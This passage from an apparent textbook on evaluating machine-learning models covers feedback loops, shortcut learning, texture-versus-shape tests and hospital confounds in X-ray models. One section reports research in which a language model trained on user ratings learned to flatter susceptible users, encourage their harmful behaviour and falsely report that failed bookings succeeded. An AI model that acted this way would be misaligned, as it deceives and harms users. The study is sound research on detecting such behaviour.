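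Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AnyGoal* with eight new tasks based on four existing ones. In one of the originals, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. An expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must push the block into a different orientation. The positions and actions in the new tasks all fall within the range of the training data, but many of their combinations are rare there.

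They trained each model only on the original tasks, then used it to plan for both the original and the new ones. The table gives the percentage of successful plans for three models that work from images and one that receives the true positions of the objects:

| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
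| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| Predictor with true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

Nam and colleagues also held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform, as we would expect if the model partly relied on what the expert usually did. But a small change does not prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions make little difference.

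On Avoid-T, the predictor with true positions learned from the same expert's behaviour and still planned perfectly, so the narrow data did not prevent a model from learning how the agent moves. LeWorldModel's failure must be partly due to how it represents images. The Sensorimotor World Model shares most of LeWorldModel's design, but its training also requires that the action be recoverable from successive representations. That may be why it did so much better on Avoid-T.

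The Stack-T results are stronger evidence that the models had not learned how the block responds to pushing. Even with true positions, the one-step prediction error was 476 times the error on Push-T. The Push-T error was tiny, but planning success also fell, from 92.7% to 70.7%. Some of that drop may be because Stack-T is a harder task.

### Predictions that change what happens

A program that only makes predictions can change its data too, if people act on them. For example, a bank that predicts that a customer will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces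 would leave it unchanged:

θ_stable minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_stable).

One of their examples is a biased coin, which we can illustrate with our own numbers. Suppose a coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody made predictions about it. Each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% raises the true chance of heads by a quarter of a point. The first model learns to predict 70%, which raises the true chance to 75%. A retrained model predicts 75%, which raises the true chance to 76.25%, and further retraining converges on a stable prediction of about 76.7%.

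The stable model accurately predicts a coin whose odds its own predictions have changed, so a test on current data would not reveal that the chance of heads was once 70%. The stable model also does not have the lowest possible loss. If the problem includes a mirror-image coin that favours tails, squared loss is lowest when the model predicts a 90% chance of heads for the first coin, even though the true chance is then only 80%. The loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because the more extreme prediction makes the outcomes easier to predict. A developer who picks the model with the lowest loss in use could therefore pick one that predicts the wrong odds.

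Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and a small change in the model cannot change the data too much. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to estimate a model's influence in a simpler case. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. The average watch time for a video is s + βf, where s is the part due to the video itself, f is the prediction and β is the strength of the site's influence. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to

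f = s / (1 − β).

With s = 10 minutes and β = 0.5, successive models might predict 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, approaching 20. Each change is β times the one before, so three versions are enough to calculate β as 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. We can then recover s as 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. This only works if s and β stay the same across versions. β can also differ between videos. An equally good video with β = 0.2 would end up with a prediction of only 12.5 minutes.

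Hardt's analysis assumes that no type of input disappears from the data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how one can disappear. Speech recognition has worked less well for non-native speakers, and some may stop using it. Later training data then come increasingly from native speakers, which makes the next model worse for non-native speakers. The developers may not notice, because the people the model fails are no longer in the data. Pagan and colleagues call this a sampling loop, and distinguish it from loops in which a decision changes people themselves, their recorded features, their outcomes or the training of the model.

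### Models that label later training data

The feedback is more direct when a model's answers become labels for its successor. If people use a model to tag their photographs and post the results online, developers may later collect those tags as training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) study what happens if each round adds m human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the latest model.

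They track a bias measure, such as the percentage of healthcare workers that the model labels as nurses. Let δ be the most by which training can shift that measure away from its level in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, called δ the calibration error. They prove that the model's bias can never differ from that of the human labels by more than

((m + k) / m) × δ.

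For example, with 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round and a calibration error of 1%, the bound is (5,000 / 1,000) × 1% = 5%. To derive this, let b be the long-run bias. Four fifths of the new labels carry that bias, so the data have a bias of 0.8b. Training adds at most 1%, so b is at most 0.8b + 1%, which means b is at most 5%. The bound would be 2% if people supplied half the labels, and there would be no bound without any human labels.

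How a model chooses its answers affects δ. Suppose two thirds of the workers in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels them all as nurses and is right 67% of the time. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the original proportions but is right only 56% of the time. Selecting between the models by accuracy therefore favours the one that makes the bias worse.

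Taori and Hashimoto ran this process on three kinds of data:

- In an image classification task where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds when 80% of the new labels came from the model. Its accuracy improved as the data set grew.
- In a task of describing photographs, women made up 70% of the people in certain activities, but the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%. With a starting error of 20 points and 80% model labels, the bound was too loose to be useful.
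- In a text task, the language model GPT-2 searched for the likeliest continuation of each prompt. The average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, against 0.1 in the human text. When it sampled its continuations instead, the number only rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

The rise to 5.7 exceeded the theoretical bound for that number of rounds. The theorem requires a δ that holds for every set of labels the model might later train on, but the experiments could only estimate it from the first model. An evaluator who estimates δ this way gets a useful warning but not a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the human labels and the kinds of input stay the same and that people post the model's answers without selecting among them.

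### Learning which users are easy to please

When a language model is trained on user ratings, its training data also depends on its own behaviour, because users can only rate the answers they get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

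In one setting, users asked for advice about personal problems, and the model could see notes about each user's character. Only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others sensible advice. For example, a man asked for help with his anger after shouting at a colleague and at his wife. The model suggested exploring the causes when the notes described him as independent, but blamed his staff and family when they described him as gullible.

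A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% of users do not prevent this. Suppose sensible advice pleases 90% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while flattery pleases 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average approval of 88.8%, flattering everyone earns 21.4%, and flattering only the susceptible users earns 90%. Ordinary users' ratings therefore heavily penalize flattering everyone, but not flattering only the susceptible users.

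Feedback therefore trains a model to distinguish between users who would rate the same answer differently, whether or not the developers want this. If a user rates good advice and merely pleasing advice equally, feedback does not train the model to tell them apart. In another setting, the model tried to make bookings with a tool that failed, and users could not see the error. Users gave higher ratings when the model falsely reported a successful booking than when it admitted the failure, so it learned to lie about the bookings.

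Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to talk users out of booking instead.

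Real users vary more than simulated ones, and notes that call a user gullible make it unusually easy for the model to tell who is susceptible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the model learned similar behaviour from subtler cues, though in some cases it had slightly more trouble telling the users apart. The results show that a model can learn this distinction from ratings, but they don't measure how often this happens in deployed systems.

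### What to check

An average score over the model's usual data will not reveal these problems. Three checks can:

- **Off-habit starting states.** Start the agent in situations that the environment allows but its policy rarely reaches, such as next to the door without the key. Cross each fact that it should remember with each place where it might need it, and test several saved versions from different stages of training. For a world model, keep the state fixed and try actions that the expert would not have taken.
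- **Logged exploration.** Record every action, whether it was random, and the state in which the agent took it. Then count how often the crossed combinations occur in the data used for the latest updates. The rate of random actions is a poor substitute for this count, as Key2Door shows.
- **A count of model-made labels.** Record whether each label came from a person or a model, and which version of the model. This gives m and k for the bound. Keep a separate set of human labels to measure how far each new version has drifted. If the feedback consists of user ratings, also compare the model's answers to different kinds of user, using conversations like those it trained on.

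## Predicting which of several useful cues training will favour

In the cow and camel example, training favours the background because it indicates the correct label more often than the animal's shape does. Counting the photographs is enough to predict this. But networks also rely on cues that are less reliable than another cue in the same input, if those cues are easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore separate two properties of a cue: its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is whatever makes a network use it more than its predictivity would justify.

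A cue is more available if its signal is large, as when a background fills most of a photograph, or if a simple calculation can extract it. A network can detect sand from the average colour, but it has to combine many edges to recognise a camel. How often a cue occurs and how early the network learns it also affect which cue training favours.

### One step of training, worked by hand

Suppose every label y is +1 or −1, and each input contains two numbers. The true cue x₁ is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The shortcut x₂ is +5 or −5, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time. Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable models, computes the score

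s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−ys)). The quantity ys is the example's margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the model becomes more confident.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change would reduce the average loss. A single example pushes a weight by y times the input, multiplied by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, that probability is 0.5 for every example, so the average pushes are:

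- true cue: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut: 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2

After one step of size 1, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, which gives these margins:

| | Shortcut agrees with the label (90%) | Shortcut conflicts with it (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the true cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the shortcut | 10 | −10 |
| Margin | 10.5 | −9.5 |

The model now relies on the shortcut because it is larger, so it gets every conflicting example wrong and scores 90%, although the true cue alone would score 100%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for a linear model to favour the shortcut: the shortcut's size times (2 × its agreement rate − 1) must exceed the true cue's size. Here the product is 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the true cue's size is 1. At 90% agreement, any shortcut more than 1.25 times as large as the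 true cue meets the condition.

The first step also makes the true cue harder to learn. On the examples where the cues agree, the model now gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.00003, so 90% of the data barely changes the weights any more. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a slight shift of the training points made it possible to separate two classes with a straight line. A network with 500 hidden units then learned only the feature that allowed this separation, and neither longer training nor a different optimiser or architecture changed this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that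 features learned early can also take up more of a network's internal activity.

### Why longer training can correct the mistake

With enough further training, the logistic regression recovers. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The proof requires a step size below about 0.31 here, so it does not cover the step size of 1 used above.

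In the example, the two kinds of training input require

w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding these conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest possible weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the maximum-margin rule gives the shortcut no weight. This result requires at least one example where the shortcut conflicts with the true cue. If the shortcut were always right, the second condition would disappear, and the rule would give the shortcut five times the weight of the true cue.

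The model recovers slowly from its early reliance on the shortcut. With steps of size 0.1, it gets the conflicting examples wrong for about the first 100 steps. After that it classifies everything correctly, but the shortcut's contribution to the score levels off at about 1.1, while the true cue's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The shortcut's contribution takes about a million steps to fall to a tenth of the true cue's, and about 58 billion to fall to a twentieth. The remaining weight on the shortcut causes no errors on inputs like those in training, but it could reverse the answer if a conflicting shortcut were much larger than usual.

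Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) prove in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this holds for a broader class of linear tasks. The shortcut's relative contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and shrinks more slowly the more often the shortcut agrees with the label.

### What prevents the correction in practice

Developers stop training long before a shortcut's weight becomes negligible. To isolate the effect of limited training time, Nagarajan and colleagues built an image set in which an added shortcut matched the label in half the images and conflicted with it in the other half. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin rule, which already has to fit the originals. But networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on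 the shortcut, so frequency alone can strengthen a shortcut.

Noise can make the maximum-margin rule itself generalise badly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same two cues as above, with a shortcut of size 10, and added 298 inputs of pure noise to each example. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, it classified all of them correctly but scored below 40% on new data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. The model used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised those that conflicted with it from chance patterns in their noise.

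Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, a linear rule that relies on the shortcut and uses the noise to memorise the exceptions needs smaller weights than any linear rule that relies more on the true cue. Longer training then moves the model towards the shortcut. Their model had only 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, although people often blame this kind of failure on having more weights than examples. It only needed enough spare capacity to memorise the exceptions.

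Variation in the true cue can also lead training to favour the background. Cows vary in shape, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images a linear model must classify correctly from content such as shape, the larger the weights it needs. A rule that uses the background for most photographs and shape only for the exceptions can therefore have smaller weights than one that uses shape for all of them.

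### Earlier evidence from nonlinear networks

Most networks have hidden layers of units between input and output, which let them compute nonlinear functions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested which functions such networks tend to learn. It measured a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the two classes. One cue needed a single piece, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. The other cues alternated between the classes in five bands and needed four pieces.

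Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which one simple cue and several complex cues each predicted the label perfectly. The networks used only the simple cue. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, and scrambling all the others made no difference. The networks still relied on the simple cue alone when added noise limited it to 95% accuracy, although any of the complex cues would have given 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore lower a model's accuracy even on data from the training distribution.

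Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. In one experiment the true cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, because some reliance is justified when both cues carry information. Networks with hidden layers relied on the shortcut too much, especially deeper ones. Fully linear models showed little of this bias. This is consistent with the logistic regression above, which favours the larger cue early in training but loses that bias later.

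They also derived the bias mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. When two cues are equally predictive, such a network always favours the more available one. The derivation uses several approximations, so it supports the experiments but does not show what a large modern network will do.

### A proof for a network trained in the ordinary way

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) followed a nonlinear network through training from start to finish. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers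 are noise.

The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise the data. Training goes through three stages:

1. **Alignment.** Each hidden unit pushes the answer towards either +1 or −1. Within a very short time, its weight on the shortcut takes the matching sign.
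2. **Rapid growth.** The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow exponentially, but the push that starts them off is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 10 when d = 100. By the end of this stage, the network's answers follow the shortcut on almost all inputs.
3. **Suppression.** This stage takes up most of the training. The network is already confident and right on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label, so they provide little gradient. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

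LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, a network given about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut approaches 100% accuracy on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones. Its overall accuracy is then about 1 − λ, where λ is the fraction of conflicting examples, so it scores higher on an ordinary held-out test when conflicts are rarer.

The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so conflicting examples have to become rarer as the inputs get longer. It does not cover a data set in which 5% of examples conflict no matter how detailed the photographs are. In simulations with d = 100 and more frequent conflicts, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

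For that case LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified model of a single hidden unit. While the shortcut dominates, the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. An XOR weight that starts at 0.001 takes about 4.6 times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case. The theorem shows that a shortcut can delay learning the true rule beyond the point where training would normally have succeeded, but not that the delay is always permanent. It assumes one shortcut, one true rule and one hidden layer.

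### When a preference for simple rules helps

Large networks can memorise randomly labelled data, yet those trained on real labels often do well on new examples. Many researchers attribute this to the same simplicity bias, because training tends to find a simple rule that also covers new cases before a complicated one that fits only the training examples. On this view, removing the bias could do more harm than good.

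Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, account for both effects by treating learning as data compression. A rule p has a total cost of

L(p) + N × (average loss of p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and N is the number of training examples. They predict that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total cost. A complicated rule has a high fixed cost, which is only worth paying if there are enough examples to benefit from its lower loss.

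Some invented numbers show what follows:

| Rule | Bits to describe it | Average loss per example, in bits | When it is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | Below 2,250 examples |
| Animal's shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | From 2,250 to 180,000 examples |
| Shape plus marks left by each camera | 10,000 | 0.05 | Above 180,000 examples |

With little data, simplicity bias leads to the background rule. With more, it leads to shape and keeps the network from using the camera marks, which may mean nothing with new cameras. With very large amounts of data, it no longer prevents the network from using them. If the background were both simpler and more accurate than shape, as in the original cow and camel example, simplicity bias would favour the background over shape, however much data came from the same source.

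Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with an added colour and an added watermark. The colour was a simple but unreliable cue. The watermark predicted the label well, but using it meant learning many separate patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one version of the task, and from digit shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory treats each switch as sudden, but real networks switched gradually, using both cues for a while. The theory has also not yet been tested on natural photographs, where cues are harder to separate.

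The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which cue training favours. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, which makes a model learn different features at more similar speeds, on classifying digits with a misleading pixel added. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Simplicity bias therefore helps when the true cue is easier to learn than the misleading one, and hurts otherwise.

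### Ranking the candidate cues before training

These results suggest a procedure for an evaluator who has the training data and knows which network the developers plan to use:

1. List the cues that might predict the label, including traces of how people collected the data. Count how often each cue is right, and how often it conflicts with the cue that the model should use. If a misleading cue is right more often than the intended one, expect the model to rely on it. If the two never conflict, the data cannot correct a preference for the wrong one.
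2. Isolate each cue by shuffling all the others between examples, so that only one still predicts the label. For photographs this may require edited or artificial images. Train the planned network on increasing amounts of this data, with the planned optimiser and starting weights. Starting weights matter because earlier training on other data can make a complicated cue cheaper to learn.
3. Estimate each cue's cost as Marty and colleagues do. Plot the loss on unseen examples against the amount of training data. The area between this curve and its final level approximates L(p). Add N times the isolated model's loss on ordinary held-out data, where N is the size of the real training set. The cue with the lowest total is the predicted favourite, but if two totals are close, expect the network to use both.
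4. Look for cues missing from the list. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to do this: train a network, block the directions in its weights that matter most, and train again so that it has to learn something else.

Learning speed alone is a less reliable guide when there are several shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, on a data set of land birds and water birds, a network at first learned one shortcut more slowly than the true cue, so a measure based on early learning missed the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tinted every test photograph green, the network's accuracy fell by about 20% or more. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and the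 difference between two colour channels, a shortcut that a person would be unlikely to list.

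## Testing which visual cues a classifier relies on

Ranking cues before training only predicts which ones the model will use. After training, an evaluator can test which cues the model's answers depend on, and two test designs are common.

In a conflict test, the evaluator sets two cues against each other and records which one the model follows:

1. Make images in which the cues indicate different classes, such as an animal with the outline of a cow and the hide of a camel.
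2. Have the model classify them.
3. Count the answers that match each cue. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, the model's shape preference is n_s / (n_s + n_t).

In a suppression test, the evaluator weakens one cue at a time and measures the fall in accuracy:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary images.
2. Alter the images to weaken one cue while changing the others as little as possible.
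3. Measure the accuracy again and divide it by the original figure. The result is the retained accuracy.
4. Repeat for the other cues. The lower the retained accuracy, the more the model relied on the missing cue.

### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose a model tells cows from camels by adding up points from two cues. A clear hide counts for 3 points and a clear outline for 2, and each cue is always right when the model can make it out. If the model can make out neither, it guesses. In ordinary photographs, the outline is clear 90% of the time but the hide only 40%, because many of the animals are far away. If whether one cue is clear is independent of whether the other is, then out of 100 photographs, both cues are clear in 36, only the outline in 54, only the hide in 4, and neither in 6.

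| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflict images, with both cues legible | Follows the hide 100% of the time |
| Ordinary photographs | 97% correct |
| Hide suppressed | 95% correct (98% retained) |
| Outline suppressed | 70% correct (72% retained) |

Texture ranks first in the conflict test, and shape ranks first in the suppression test. Both rankings are correct for this model. The conflict result predicts that the model will fail to classify a breed of cow with a camel-coloured hide. The suppression result is the better guide to how the model will perform when fog hides the outlines.

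Suppressing a cue can also fail to show that the model relies on it. If both cues were clearly visible in every photograph, removing either one would not lower accuracy, and the model would seem to rely on neither. An evaluator has to remove both at once to see the effect.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known conflict test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) scan an image with small learned filters, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Many researchers believed that these networks recognised objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

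Geirhos and colleagues first tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. This could not show that missing texture was the cause, because networks tend to do badly on any image unlike their training data. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these conflict images, in 16 categories, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then clicked a category.

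Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its share of shape answers rose to 81%, which shows that the architecture does not make the texture bias inevitable.

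### Objections to the forced choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise objections to this experiment. The "texture" taken from an elephant or a clock also carries colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads it over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. When cues conflict, a model can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the model rarely needs that cue to classify images.

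The scoring is also flawed because it ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network whose answers match the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same preference score as one whose answers match them in 8% and 2%. The lower rates are more realistic. When CNNs classified the conflict images using all the ImageNet categories, their answers matched the shape category in only 4% of images on average and the texture category in 21%, so most answers were not counted.

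Kim and colleagues replaced the conflict images with a test that shows shape and texture separately, using categories with a distinctive shape (such as clocks) or a distinctive texture (such as strawberries). They score a network by how high it ranks the right category among all its categories. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the original conflict images. But they chose categories in which each cue is easy to recognise, and the images no longer put the two cues in conflict. An even score therefore shows that the network can use both cues, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

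### What happens when a cue is missing

Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues instead. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They checked these alterations with standard image measurements. The smoothing filter roughly halved the measures of texture and preserved about 80% of the measures of shape.

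Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. The table gives the retained accuracy, in percent:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

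Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than removing texture did, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. They think the earlier conflict results may also reflect this reliance, since the texture images contained local shapes.

When ResNet-50 networks were trained on data sets other than ImageNet, the cues they relied on varied with the kind of image. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape. Medical networks depended more on colour, which matters in stained tissue and skin images, though results varied a lot between data sets. Satellite networks depended more on texture than either of the others, probably because fields and housing estates have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a finding about ImageNet networks holds for a model trained on other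 images.

The altered images are themselves a distribution shift, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to abandon silhouettes. Shuffling creates unnatural straight edges between pieces, which may cause some of the fall to 28%. The modern ResNet-50 may look more robust partly because its training included images with blocks cut out. Burgert and colleagues tested a second alteration for each cue, with different side effects, and found similar patterns. This makes an artefact a less likely explanation, but it does not remove the shift.

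### Making the alterations equally damaging

A comparison between cues also assumes that each alteration does the same amount of harm. If shuffling destroys most of what distinguishes a cat from a dog and smoothing destroys little, any classifier will seem to rely on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe every image with the same hand-designed measurements, which do not depend on the network under test, and calculate

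J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories).

The damage from an alteration is 1 − J_altered / J_original. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25.

They compared blurring, which targets texture, with a rubber-sheet distortion that targets shape. When the two did equal damage, all five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

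Matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. Even at one setting where they had not matched the damage, blurring lowered accuracy more than distortion did in four of the five networks. Blurring also harms shape. At that setting, one measure of how well edges survive fell to 79% of its original value and another to 57%. Their index equalises the total damage but does not separate damage to texture from damage to shape.

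All of these results fit a network that depends heavily on small-scale detail and much less on how an object's parts are arranged. Whether that detail counts as texture or as local shape depends on how the experimenter alters the image. A report that a classifier "relies on texture" is therefore hard to use unless it includes the type and strength of the alteration.

### Pneumonia, or the hospital it came from

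A medical model may rely on a misleading cue unrelated to the patient's body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from Indiana University's network.

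A CNN trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH detected pneumonia less well in the Indiana images than in images of new patients from the two training hospitals. Its AUC was 0.815 in Indiana and 0.931 on the new patients. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

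The combined score of 0.931 is misleading even for the training hospitals. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score is higher because the model could also rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% confidence.

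That shows the cue was available, not that the pneumonia model used it. To test for use, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
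| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on patients from the training hospitals, but they did no better on patients from Indiana. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the models scored almost equally well on both groups. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, because the experiment changed little else.

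The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The hospitals also differed in how their images were labelled, as well as in how the images looked. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Models trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, so moving to a new hospital does not always cause a measurable drop in performance.

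The study also shows how easily an evaluator can overlook a cue. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the emergency department's scanners stored them with light and dark reversed. Conflict and suppression tests only cover cues that someone has thought of. Testing at an outside hospital can expose an unsuspected problem, but it doesn't identify the cue that caused it.

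### Reversing the link in medical images

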